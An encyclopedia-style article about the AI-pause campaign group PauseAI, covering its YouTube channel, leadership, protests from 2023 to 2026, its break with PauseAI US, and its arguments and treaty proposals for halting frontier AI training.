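# The PauseAI YouTube channel: protest footage, talks and campaign videos

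## PauseAI and how its channel is run

PauseAI is an international campaign group that wants governments to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems. It has accounts on nine online platforms, including YouTube. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded the group in Utrecht in May 2023. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, he put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the existential risks from AI. The main one is extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all people. The group's first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, which only a handful of people attended.

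The name comes from a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, called for a pause in AI development. Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, for Fortune, that the institute has since become PauseAI's largest single funder. PauseAI itself demands an international treaty in which states agree to stop training more powerful general AI until developers know how to build it safely and the public can keep it under democratic control. The treaty would apply to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The group most wants to prevent an uncontrolled race to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks.

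Meindertsma started with a server on Discord, a chat platform, and a weekly group call. Volunteers who joined online then set up groups in their own countries, often starting alone by handing out flyers or writing to politicians. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a fundraising appeal by da Rui and Fournes, reports that by mid-2026 there were more than fifteen national groups and about two hundred people a month were applying to volunteer. PauseAI gave its membership as 2,000 in a 2024 job advertisement, but as just over 600, in thirteen countries, in its September 2025 newsletter. Neither document defines a member, but the group was opening chapters throughout that time, so it had probably changed whom it counted.

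Maxime Fournes, who co-wrote the appeal, is now PauseAI's chief executive. He had worked for about ten years in deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems, and then worked unpaid for two years, mostly building up the French group. Until December 2025, about twenty people ran PauseAI, with a different subset attending each meeting. A small paid executive team then replaced them, and Meindertsma became chair of the board. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a report on a London march in February 2026, identifies Fournes as chief executive.

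### PauseAI and PauseAI US

The international organisation is legally a Dutch foundation, Stichting PauseAI. People inside the movement often call it PauseAI Global to tell it apart from the national groups, which typically have their own websites, social media accounts and legal entities.

PauseAI US is one of these separate bodies, and the one outsiders most easily confuse with the parent. Holly Elmore founded it and runs it from Berkeley. She has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and used to work on wild animal welfare at a think tank. In *Holly Elmore*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, she writes that the institute's letter, which gave the movement its name, showed her an approach nobody was trying. PauseAI's *Legal information* lists PauseAI US as a California nonprofit, registered on 24 January 2024, with Elmore as its contact.

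Elmore is not on PauseAI's staff, though descriptions of her role can suggest otherwise. VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI*, from February 2024, called her the "lead organizer of Pause AI (U.S.)", and PauseAI's website has listed her among its national chapter heads. PauseAI also has its own organising director, Irina Tavera, so a reader who sees Elmore described as "US organiser" could easily take her for a member of Tavera's team. Da Rui and Fournes open their appeal by noting that PauseAI US is a distinct entity with its own leaders and approach, and in 2026 PauseAI publicly broke with it in *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*.

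Elmore also distinguishes between the two organisations. In April 2026 a man allegedly tried to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and reporters found that he had posted on PauseAI's Discord server. Both organisations condemned the attack. Elmore told Goldman that the server was public and global, and separate from the channels PauseAI US uses for organising.

A speech by Elmore, or a film of a protest that PauseAI US organised, is part of PauseAI's channel only if PauseAI uploaded it. The boundary between PauseAI and the other national groups may be changing, though. PauseAI licenses its name to its chapters and can revoke the licence. By mid-2026 it was also arranging to own the web domains and social media channels the chapters rely on, so that it could grant or withdraw those too, but it had not finished.

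### What the channel holds

PauseAI states on its website that the international entity manages the organisation's social media accounts, including YouTube. Other public information about the channel comes from the group's job advertisements and newsletters, posts by current and former staff, and press reports. These contain no opening date for the channel, no list of uploads, and no title of a video that PauseAI certainly uploaded itself. An inventory can therefore list only kinds of video, with examples whose uploader is uncertain or is clearly someone else.

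PauseAI produces footage of street protests, talks at its conferences, interviews, and clips for social media. Many of the clips are probably short-form videos, which are vertical, usually about a minute long, and made for YouTube Shorts, TikTok and Instagram Reels. PauseAI has accounts on all three platforms.

Among the talks, Connor Leahy's at the first PauseCon is the most likely to be a PauseAI upload, because PauseAI ran the event. Leahy is a prominent campaigner on AI risk, and PauseCon is the group's training conference for volunteers. The first one brought more than fifty people to London in June 2025. *Roundup of recent interviews on AI* lists the talk among videos its author watched on YouTube but does not name the uploader.

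It is also unclear whether PauseAI uploaded an interview from September 2025 to its channel. Tom Bibby, who was handling PauseAI's communications, interviewed Michaël Trazzi on the third day of Trazzi's hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. PauseAI recommended the interview in its newsletter, in a list that also included other people's videos, and said in the same issue that it was not behind the strike. The newsletter link doesn't prove that PauseAI uploaded the interview, and Bibby could have published it under his own name.

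Some recordings that could be mistaken for PauseAI videos come from other organisations. Meindertsma took part in a public discussion at an Amsterdam debating centre. Pakhuis de Zwijger's *AI existential risk and what to do about it* lists a livestream of the event on the YouTube channel of the Existential Risk Observatory, a different organisation. In February 2026, UC Berkeley (2026) released a talk by Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, as a podcast episode with a link to a video of it on YouTube. Nothing about the talk except her job title connects it to PauseAI's channel.

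The playlists also cause confusion, because a YouTube playlist can consist entirely of other people's videos, and each view counts towards the channel that uploaded the video. PauseAI's *Learn Why AI Safety Matters* offers newcomers a "PauseAI Playlist", which the group compiled from what it calls diverse sources. A person could watch all of it without seeing anything PauseAI made. The videos run from one minute to one hour and assume no prior knowledge.

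PauseAI's press page links to two more compilations, one of over twenty podcasts and talks featuring people from the group and the other of over twenty French podcasts with Fournes. Here the speakers do belong to PauseAI, but they are guests, and the host chose the questions, edited the recording and supplied most of the audience. Other guest appearances include Meindertsma's conversation on Clearer Thinking, a podcast about ideas and psychology, and Bibby's interview with the broadcaster Trish Wood. Such appearances are evidence of how PauseAI's people argue, and the group clearly values them, since its policy plan for 2024 and 2025 lists articles, interviews, podcasts and events as its means of informing the public and does not mention making videos.

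YouTube was not PauseAI's main online platform in that period either. The page with the policy plan directs readers to X for the group's social media posts and describes the Discord server as by far its most active community, with about a hundred messages a day.

### Who makes the videos

The 2024 advertisement for a communications director is the most direct description of how PauseAI produced video in its early years. The director would be the group's second paid employee, after an organising director. Everyone else was a volunteer, some of them full-time. The new director would lead a team of volunteers, "some of whom create and edit videos", and run the group's Twitter, Facebook, TikTok, LinkedIn, YouTube, Instagram and Substack accounts. The director would also write posts, make videos, follow AI news, run advertising campaigns and make changes to the website. PauseAI offered €40,000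 to €60,000 a year. Experience of making videos was only "a plus", which suggests that YouTube was one outlet among many. The vacancy closed in March 2025.

Bibby held the post later that year. PauseAI's newsletter *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* calls him its Comms Director. He has since left. In *Videos covering AI news and politics*, a Manifund appeal for money to make his own videos, he writes that the job "primarily involved producing social media content", along with appearances on podcasts and national radio. Before that job, he ran a YouTube channel about football. So for a time PauseAI had a paid employee who knew YouTube and worked mainly on social media content. He does not say how much of that content was video, or how much of the video went to YouTube.

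In September 2025 PauseAI announced a grant from the Future of Life Institute and four new paid roles: a policy director, a community manager, and leaders for the British and French groups. None was for a video maker, though PauseAI also promised more social media content and advertising. When PauseAI next advertised for a communications director, the job had changed. *Communications Director Vacancy* describes someone who designs a strategy, builds a system that turns AI news into finished content, writes training materials for volunteers and chapters, handles the press and tracks audience growth. The director still has to produce "high-quality content (written, visual, video)", but now as a model for others to follow. A portfolio of such work is now required. The vacancy doesn't name any platform, and the salary is unchanged.

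| | 2024 advertisement | Advertisement after the 2025 grant |
|---|---|---|
| Works with | The founder, Meindertsma | The chief executive, to whom the director reports |
| Main work | Running accounts and creating posts and videos | Strategy, production systems, training and measurement |
| Place of video | Volunteers create and edit it; the director makes some too | One format in which the director sets the standard |
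| YouTube | One of seven accounts to run | Not mentioned |

Jonathan Moody now has the post. If his work follows the advertisement, most of the filming and editing has gone back to volunteers or the chapters. PauseAI does train people for this work. The programme at the first PauseCon had volunteers make social media posts, and PauseAI's *PauseCon London 2026* promised lessons in social media strategy. But the chapters have their own priorities. The British group, which organises some of the movement's largest protests, says in *One year of PauseAI UK* that it does not regard persuading more of the public as its comparative advantage, partly because other organisations already put a lot of money into mass communications.

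PauseAI's budget limits what it can do with its channel. According to da Rui and Fournes, the organisation spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, or under $200,000 a year, while supporting groups in more than fifteen countries. One communications director on the advertised salary would take between a fifth and a third of an average year's budget. Video comes late in their plans for future spending. With $300,000 a year, PauseAI could keep its executive team and hold two conferences. With about $1 million, it would hire organisers, a policy director, an operations director and a fundraiser. Only at around $3.5 million would it add "a proper content team" and run its first paid campaigns. PauseAI had listed advertising among the director's duties in 2024 and promised it again in September 2025, but had evidently done little of it by the middle of 2026.

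At that point the group had enough money to last until October. Its French chapter was still active afterwards. Boero (2026) reported in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* that the chapter had called for a march on 14 November from the American embassy to the Chinese one. This is weak evidence about the international organisation, because the French chapter supports itself and has its own paid staff and more than a hundred paying members. The YouTube channel depends on the international budget.

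## What the protest recordings show

Street protests are among the cheapest things PauseAI can film, and the group has held them since its first weeks. The footage is scattered. Campaign for AI Safety (2023), another campaign group, directed people to its LinkedIn page for highlights and speeches from the October 2023 protests. PauseAI's (2026) press release about its London march linked to a collection of photos and videos. Some of this material, and footage of the group's other protests, may also be on PauseAI's YouTube channel, but there is no evidence that it is.

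### From two people to about a thousand

The protest outside Microsoft's Brussels office on 23 May 2023 usually counts as PauseAI's first, but PauseAI's own list includes earlier gatherings outside the London office of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on 19 May and outside OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May. Joseph Miller, who now directs PauseAI UK, told a local newspaper that he attended the first London protest, which Alistair Stewart organised: "There were just the two of us" (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). The organisers of an early DeepMind protest wanted a worldwide moratorium on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. They hoped to return every week, promised respectful conversations with DeepMind's staff, and considered wearing costumes.

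By the autumn PauseAI was timing its protests to international summits. On 21 October 2023 it held protests in several countries, ahead of the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The announcement, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, called on politicians to stop companies from building a superintelligence. PauseAI wanted regulation and hardware restrictions to apply before training starts, because it is hard to stop a finished model from spreading. It then protested at Bletchley Park on 1 November, and in thirteen countries before the Seoul summit in May 2024. According to PauseAI, it held a larger round of protests for the French summit in February 2025, when protesters in Kenya and the Democratic Republic of Congo joined in.

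PauseAI also lists a February 2024 protest outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters among its milestones. Elmore, the head of an organisation that the international group has since disowned, led the protest. The protesters opposed military uses of AI and the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.

The DeepMind protest of 30 June 2025 had a much narrower aim. At the Seoul summit, Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to test its models rigorously and be open about who did the testing. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most advanced model, without a testing report. PauseAI complained that the "model card" Google published a month later was thin and did not mention outside evaluation, and that Google would not tell a reporter whether governments had been involved. The protesters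 asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to name the outside testers and government agencies involved in each release. PauseAI conceded that the models of the day could not cause mass destruction, but it worried about the precedent, because a company that ignored its promises while the risks were low would be unlikely to keep them as the risks grew. The protest was the group's biggest up to that point, though Transformer put attendance at only a few dozen.

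The London march of 28 February 2026 was several times larger, and the best estimate is about 300 marchers. PauseAI counted more than 300. Transformer estimated 300 at the peak, and reported that Pull the Plug, the British campaign that organised the march with PauseAI, put the total for the day at 500. The 500 includes people at an assembly held afterwards. In a summary on its list of posts, however, PauseAI wrote that around 500 people marched, which seems to confuse the two figures. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered "thousands", far more than in any other account.

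Two more protests followed in the autumn. On 15 September campaigners stood outside Downing Street, the British prime minister's office, and demanded stronger safeguards on advanced AI. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) linked the protest to a warning by a researcher at the AI company Anthropic that the chance of human extinction within a decade was above 10%. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign within days. On 21 November PauseAI held what it called its largest rally, with around 1,000 people. The evidence for that number is thin. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), a short article about a different march, mentions the rally in passing and gives neither the place nor the source of the count. A crowd of that size is plausible after September's surge of interest, but the figure may be PauseAI's own.

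| Date | Place | Main demand | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2023 | Microsoft, Brussels | A pause | A handful |
| 21 October 2023 | Several countries | No superintelligence; rules that apply before training | No figure |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | International regulation | No figure |
| 12 February 2024 | OpenAI, San Francisco | No military AI, no AGI | No figure |
| 30 June 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | Keep promises on safety testing | A few dozen |
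| 28 February 2026 | King's Cross, London | Chief executives to back a pause publicly | About 300 marching, 500 over the day |
| 15 September 2026 | Downing Street, London | Stronger safeguards on advanced AI | No figure |
| 21 November 2026 | Not reported | A formal moratorium | About 1,000 |

*One year of PauseAI UK* reports that attendance at the British group's protests has doubled roughly every seven months, and presents this as a sign that a large movement is feasible. At that rate, forty people in June 2025 would have become about ninety by the following February. The London march drew more than three times that, but PauseAI's partners probably account for much of the difference, so the march's size is weak evidence of how fast PauseAI's own following was growing.

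### What PauseAI wants a protest to show

PauseAI wants its protests to send the four signals that the American sociologist Charles Tilly saw in social movements: worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. In Tilly's account, a movement has to convince the public and the authorities that its members are respectable, that they agree on what they want, that there are many of them, and that they will make sacrifices to get it. The organisers of *PauseCon London 2025* hoped their June 2025 protest would build their numbers and catch the attention of the public, the media and British politicians. Da Rui and Fournes argue that the movement as a whole may make efforts to govern AI significantly more likely to succeed.

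PauseAI takes special care to show worthiness. The group calls itself "mainstream-coded", which suggests a protest that an ordinary voter could imagine joining. In the charter of its international federation, PauseAI (2026) insists that it is not against technology and does not want to stop AI development permanently. Stop AI, the other major protest group in Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, offers a contrast. According to Goldman, its best-known moment came when a member of its defence team served OpenAI's Sam Altman with a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theatre. That made national news, but a cautious voter would probably not want to do the same.

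On video, these signals depend heavily on which footage the editor picks. A tight shot can make three hundred people look like a much larger crowd, and a shot of one odd placard can spoil the impression made by an afternoon of good behaviour.

### The London march up close

The London march is PauseAI's best-documented protest. Marchers walked from OpenAI's office through the streets around King's Cross to the offices of Google and Meta, briefly stopping traffic on a main road. A cyclist playing Daft Punk rode at the back. At each stop, an emcee called Lydia warmed up the crowd and then handed over to a speaker.

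PauseAI's own speakers talked mostly about catastrophe and how to prevent it. Irina Tavera warned about autonomous weapons and compared the moment to the arrival of nuclear weapons, when states also had to choose between competing and cooperating. Other speakers had different concerns. Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, talked about corporate power and, according to Transformer, hardly mentioned AI. Outside Meta, Lydia asked the crowd whether they trusted the technology companies with their jobs, their data and their children, and they shouted "no!" each time.

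The signs were just as mixed. AI Productivity's *Hundreds March Through London's AI Tech Hub in Organized Anti-AI Protest* records "Pause before there's cause", "EXTINCTION=BAD" and "Demis the Menace", a joke about Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. One illustrator had spent six hours making a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". Many marchers told Transformer's reporter they were worried about data centres and their water use.

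PauseAI officially demanded that the chief executives of the leading AI companies say publicly that they supported a pause, as a first step towards binding international regulation. Hassabis had already said he would support one in principle, so the marchers were asking the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, to do the same. They also wanted the British government to legislate.

Fournes tried to present this variety as a strength. Outside DeepMind he told the crowd that they did not agree on everything but had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down". This is a looser kind of unity than Tilly had in mind, and it has drawbacks. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) is by a first-time protester who joined the march believing that superintelligence would kill everyone, and left with mixed feelings. The writer is otherwise optimistic about AI and thinks the worry about water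 is "dumb". Some people who work on AI safety have a related objection, that a coalition of artists, environmentalists and trade unionists may win rules on image generators or data centres that do nothing about extinction risk, or even concentrate AI in a few big companies.

That worry looks a little stronger after December 2026, when Pull the Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion led hundreds of people to Downing Street in a march that reused the February event's title, "March Against the Machines". Mills names only those two groups as organisers and reports that the marchers wanted immediate state controls on AI and on the growth of data centres. For PauseAI, though, the alternative in February was probably a much smaller march about a single complaint, with perhaps fifty people instead of three hundred, which would have made a weaker film.

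### "Demis Hassabis, reckless!"

The "Demis the Menace" sign was mild, but it mocked a man whose support for a pause PauseAI was citing that same afternoon as an example to other chief executives. Marcus Abramovitch had already criticized such tactics in an online argument among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. He called PauseAI's protests juvenile stunts that make people in AI safety look less serious, and wrote that the protesters did things like calling Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, evil.

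When asked for evidence, Abramovitch searched YouTube for "pause ai protest" and posted the first result. In it, protesters chant that OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral "suck", and shout "Demis Hassabis, reckless!" and the same about Amodei. Nobody in the video calls anyone evil, and Abramovitch accepted that he might have misremembered. But he stood by his main point, that such chants were unlikely to build the relationships that policy work needs and would make the cause look ridiculous to onlookers who knew little about it.

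One commenter called the Hassabis chant "pretty tame" for a protest, having looked up others and quickly found signs accusing a university of funding genocide. If a grassroots movement ever won an international pause, the commenter added, it would not be surprising if its members had once shouted that AI companies were reckless. The commenter also suspected that Abramovitch simply did not want PauseAI to succeed. Abramovitch answered that he was unsure whether a pause was a good idea and wished PauseAI's supporters were less sure too.

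Nobody in the exchange identified who uploaded the video or which organisation ran the protest. The top search result can come from any channel, and PauseAI US runs the American protests. The video is therefore evidence of what a curious stranger might have found first, but not of what PauseAI chooses to publish.

The chant "sucks" conveys only dislike, but a company could answer the charge that it is "reckless", meaning that it is taking risks it should not take. When protesters shout "reckless" after a man's name, it could mean either that he is acting recklessly or that he is a reckless person, and PauseAI soon had to decide whether that difference mattered.

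### The break with PauseAI US

PauseAI publicly withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US in 2026, apparently around the start of September. Fournes announced it by email. PauseAI disendorsed the "current PauseAI US leadership", a narrower wording than most people remember, and added that it looked forward to working with supporters in the United States.

The main reason PauseAI gave was its rule that members could criticize harmful actions but not attack people's character, which it said was "not aligned with our fundamental commitment to nonviolence". It argued that a movement could not win by vilifying the people it was trying to persuade to negotiate. Its code of conduct already had a similar rule, telling members to "critique ideas, not people". The attacks on Altman's home that spring had also alarmed the group. In *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, written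 after the attacks, it called violence morally wrong and contrary to its aims.

Elmore takes nearly the opposite approach. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith took a job at Anthropic, he published a long explanation admitting that companies like it might destroy humanity's future. In public comments quoted in *The moral critic of the AI industry*, an interview with her, Elmore called him a "sellout" and dismissed his explanation as "grade A cope", slang for self-deception. She believes it is wrong to work for the AI companies or to defend them, and that there is no "right" way to deliver this criticism because its targets do not want to hear it. She thinks that the world faces an emergency, that polite criticism is too easy to ignore, and that an angry confrontation can start to change someone's mind. She also believes that naming people brings in donations and recruits. She has argued for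 putting those who build superintelligence on trial, modelled on the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders after the Second World War.

Much of the criticism of PauseAI's rule came from people who wanted it to break with Elmore anyway. They argued that conduct is the best evidence of character, and that a movement has to be able to say whom it doesn't trust. If the head of a company has repeatedly broken safety promises, they said, the public needs to know that before it accepts another. They also found it absurd to treat harsh words as violence. Others defended Elmore's manner on tactical grounds. Scholars of social movements describe a "radical flank effect", in which an extreme group makes a moderate one look reasonable. Someone who warns that a company may kill everyone, but speaks delicately about its staff, can also sound as if they don't believe the warning.

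The rule's defenders argued on practical grounds that researchers inside the companies can supply evidence for campaigners to take to politicians, but have little reason to help people who want to put them on trial. They also argued that people change sides more easily if nobody has called them wicked. One person had hesitated to join PauseAI UK because they believed it endorsed Elmore's approach. Some commenters suspected that money was also a factor, since several funders disliked PauseAI US.

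Distinguishing between individuals and organisations answers most of the objections. Members can judge Altman or Amodei however they like, while PauseAI sticks to what it can document. It had followed this approach outside DeepMind in June 2025, when it listed the promises it thought Google had broken and asked the company to keep them. An organisation's verdict on someone's character tends to become a party line that members with differing views then have to defend. That risk is a better argument for the rule than the appeal to nonviolence, which makes an insult sound like an assault. The rule also suits the London demand, because there is little point in asking chief executives to support a pause if nothing they say could change your opinion of them.

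The break may not help PauseAI's reputation much. A reader commenting on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, the fundraising appeal by da Rui and Fournes, had warned that the public does not distinguish PauseAI from PauseAI US, so whatever one does reflects on the other. PauseAI US kept its name, so a stranger who sees a clip of its next protest will still think it shows PauseAI.

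## How the talks and short videos argue for a pause

Protest chants can state PauseAI's demand but leave little room for its reasons, which it gives in talks, interviews and clips. It wants every speaker to give roughly the same reasons. According to PauseAI's *Growth strategy*, its messages often explain the problem and the solution, and inspire people to act. Its playbook for spokespeople sets out the minimum that each of them should be able to explain to anyone from a journalist to a neighbour.

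### From the danger to the treaty

PauseAI tells its speakers to start with what people have already seen AI do, such as writing emails or replacing customer service staff, and to keep science fiction out of the opening. They then explain that AI is improving quickly and that the companies building it expect to reach human-level AI within a few years. Their central claim comes next, that nobody knows how to make such a system safe. PauseAI's *Communication Strategy* argues that engineers do not program today's models as they would ordinary software. It calls the models "digital brains" that nobody understands well enough to predict what they can do or to control them properly. On this view, a sufficiently capable model could be dangerous even without feelings.

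PauseAI's *Theory of Change* argues that competition keeps AI companies from stopping on their own. The company with the best model can charge far more for it, and the country that leads the race gains economic and strategic power. People inside the companies tend to understand the risks but have strong incentives to make AI more capable instead of safer. A company that stopped alone would lose customers while its rivals went on creating the same danger, so PauseAI concludes that a pause has to apply to everyone.

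PauseAI (2025) proposed that the treaty create an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Developers would need its approval before starting a large training run, and again before releasing the model. They could train a powerful general model only if they could guarantee its safety, so if that turned out to be impossible, they could never train one. In a newer version, PauseAI (2026) would also let a large enough group of countries veto the release of a superhuman system even if it was safe, for instance because they objected to the values its makers had given it.

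The 2025 proposal counts a general model as powerful if it passes any one of three lines:

- more than 10<sup>12</sup> parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model
- more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations during training
- an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects

PauseAI (2024) had used the first two lines to define "more powerful than GPT-4". Today's frontier models are well beyond GPT-4, so a treaty with these limits would go further than the word "pause" suggests, stopping companies from training replacements for models they already sell as well as better ones.

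PauseAI thinks a pause is feasible mainly because frontier AI needs a lot of rare hardware. According to PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 Nvidia chips that cost about $10,000 each, or $250 million in total. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures roughly 90% of modern AI chips. Governments could therefore watch a few companies instead of the whole world. PauseAI also thinks one of these suppliers, or a government with power over it, could bring about a pause by cutting off the chips without waiting for a treaty.

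Checking that nobody cheats is harder. PauseAI lists ten methods, and most have an obvious weakness. Satellites can detect the heat from a data centre, but its owner could build it underground. Inspectors need the host country's permission, and owners can fake a chip's location. PauseAI would combine several methods. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) proposes a similar treaty and acknowledges that telling harmless AI work from dangerous work would be difficult.

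PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* also cites earlier agreements, including the Montreal Protocol, which cut emissions of ozone-depleting gases by more than 99%, and the United Nations' 2005 declaration against human cloning. About 60 countries have since banned human cloning at least partly. But da Rui and Fournes concede that states restricted cloning without much public pressure, and that companies and governments have far stronger reasons to continue developing AI. David Gould, of PauseAI Australia, first put the chance of a pause treaty at about 15%. He has since raised his estimate, but it is still well below 50%.

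The argument ends by asking people to act. PauseAI's *Take action* invites them to email a politician, lobby, protest, sign petitions or join the group. PauseAI is keenest on emails, which it calls "completely overpowered", gaming slang for unfairly effective.

### What fits into a minute

The playbook has suggested wording for each message. The lines for the first three, on what AI can already do, how fast it is improving and how little time is left, come to about ninety words, or some forty seconds of speech. A one-minute clip that used them all would have about twenty seconds left when the speaker reached the claim that nobody can make AI safe. To include a demand and a request too, an editor would have to cut most of the build-up and everything about thresholds and inspections. Those details are what a sceptic most needs to hear, so a clip probably works best as an invitation to something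 longer.

In an hour-long interview on Clearer Thinking, Meindertsma had time to define his terms. According to a summary of the episode, *Should we pause AI development* (2024), he explained early on what he means by a pause and by "provably safe" AI, then discussed weaknesses in cybersecurity. He also took questions about researchers who see great danger in AI but keep building it, and about whether to centralise its development.

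In March 2026 Elmore was the guest on WXXI's *The movement to head off an AI catastrophe* (2026), a 52-minute programme from a public broadcaster in New York State. She covered every step of the argument, but her host only turned to the details of a treaty near the end, which left little time to discuss them.

Talks to supporters can take the danger for granted. According to *Roundup of recent interviews on AI*, Leahy told volunteers at PauseCon that "we've failed spectacularly", but that it was not over and they should be politically active. PauseAI Oxford's *How to Pause AI Development* advertised a talk by Joseph Miller at the group's second meeting, with practical details of how the group is trying to get a pause and what the audience could do.

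### The rules behind the messages

PauseAI forbids its members to publish AI-generated images or videos, because using them to warn about AI would look hypocritical. Members may still use AI for research and for trying out ideas. The rule denies PauseAI, which has little money, a cheap way to make videos. It also makes volunteers more likely to film real people, which suits a group that wants to look like ordinary citizens.

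Speakers must stay out of party politics, and PauseAI takes no position on anything except AI. Da Rui and Fournes think that the movement has to reach critical mass within two to three years and that it can only do so with language that appeals to people across the political mainstream.

The group also bans what it calls tactical self-censorship. Some AI policy organisations understate how worried they are, or ask for less than they think necessary, because they fear losing credibility. PauseAI objects that if everyone did this, nobody would be left to tell the public the truth. To avoid exaggerating, speakers are supposed to stress uncertainty and avoid predicting that AI will take over or giving a date for it. They are also supposed to cite surveys of experts, because many people at first dismiss talk of extinction as crazy.

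Finally, the speakers have to insist that superhuman AI is not inevitable, because PauseAI believes that dread stops people from acting and that fatalism is comfortable because it excuses them from doing anything. They argue that building superhuman AI takes highly paid engineers, specialised hardware from a handful of companies, and a public that lets it happen.

The last two rules are hard to follow together in a short clip, because the speaker has to admit to being afraid that everyone might die and then, within seconds, make the viewer feel that writing an email is worthwhile.

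### Meindertsma and Elmore

Meindertsma mostly argues that politicians are overlooking the existential risk from AI. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Joep Meindertsma on the Existential Threat Posed by Artificial Intelligence*, he complains that members of Congress will discuss fake news, bias, job losses and cyberattacks, but rarely this risk. He cites an average estimate among AI researchers of a 14% chance that superintelligence leads to a very bad outcome, such as human extinction. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which he wrote with Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system for restricting the computing power needed to train a dangerous model.

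Elmore spends much more time on the companies. On WXXI she began by saying that OpenAI had got from GPT-2 to GPT-3 just by adding computing power, and that if AI then helps to build better AI, progress could outrun any law aimed at one harm at a time. She soon turned to Anthropic. Her host played a clip of Dario Amodei saying that nobody can stop the AI "bus", only steer it, because other companies and then China would carry on. Elmore called this an excuse for doing a bad thing, and accused him of asking politicians for regulation while his lobbyists worked against it.

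She also criticized people who join such companies hoping to make them safer. She compared them to untrained spies who move to another country, take its money, make all their friends there and end up on its side. She said they imagine that they will be present at the decisive moment and refuse to go ahead, but she would rather nobody were in a position to make that decision.

Elmore's approach gives viewers someone to be angry with, which probably makes for livelier video than Meindertsma's account of trapped companies and uninformed politicians. Her argument also differs from PauseAI's, which attributes the race to incentives that no company can escape alone. Elmore thinks Anthropic could do a great deal on its own by shutting down. If she is right, its executives deserve more blame than PauseAI's theory implies, and a single company's decision matters more.

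### Would China stop?

The most common objection to a pause is that China would keep going. Elmore's host quoted a version of this objection from Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, who said he would be very much in favour of pausing AI completely if America had no adversaries.

Elmore replied that Chinese companies depend on American ones, through distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), leaks and espionage. She likened them to a water-skier, who can go as fast as the boat but never overtake it, and who would stop if the boat did. This is only partly convincing, because although copying helps followers keep up, a company with its own chips and researchers would still make progress after the leader stopped, just more slowly.

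PauseAI has given two answers on whether the United States could pause without China, and they don't fit together well. On its feasibility page, it argues that a ban in the United States, or even in California alone, would be enough for now because China seems "pretty far behind". That assessment of China is out of date, since the best Chinese models now trail the American ones by months. Da Rui and Fournes instead promise "never a unilateral pause". Their position is stronger because a treaty would require China to stop too.

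It is unclear whether China would sign. Da Rui and Fournes argue that the race is partly self-fulfilling, because American hawks invoke China to justify speed and China speeds up in response. They note that a Communist Party plenum in 2024 called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety, that China's 2025 safety framework lists loss of control among the risks it tracks, and that leading Chinese scientists have signed warnings about catastrophic risk. They also mention a reported Chinese plan to spend $295 billion on data centres, and admit that PauseAI has no organised presence in Asia. There is evidence that Chinese officials share some of these concerns, but not that they would accept inspectors.

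Chip controls are the fallback if some countries stay out of a pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, on an earlier debate among people who all feared AI, records some agreement that participating governments would ban exports of high-performance chips to those countries. Such bans would probably delay them. According to PauseAI, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC already makes fairly advanced chips without ASML's best machines, though a large share are faulty.

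The objection applies more strongly to a purely national pause. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules in place, according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders' office. Campaigners who met Congressional staff around a 2026 PauseCon asked for a treaty between the United States and China, as *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* recounts.

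### What happens when the pause ends

A pause could also cause problems when it ends. Suppose governments forbid large training runs for five years, while factories keep making chips and the world's supply of computing power doubles every year. When the ban ends, a company could use 32 times as much computing power as before in a single step. Without the pause, it would have scaled up gradually and might have noticed problems along the way. AI researchers call this stockpile of computing power a hardware overhang.

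To address this, PauseAI proposes limiting not only training runs but also advances in chip design and manufacturing, and the publication of algorithms that make training more efficient. Elmore also wants to limit chip production. With fewer and slower chips, less computing power would accumulate during a pause. PauseAI also supports these measures because training keeps getting cheaper. It expects that someone could one day train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer, without a large data centre that satellites could detect.

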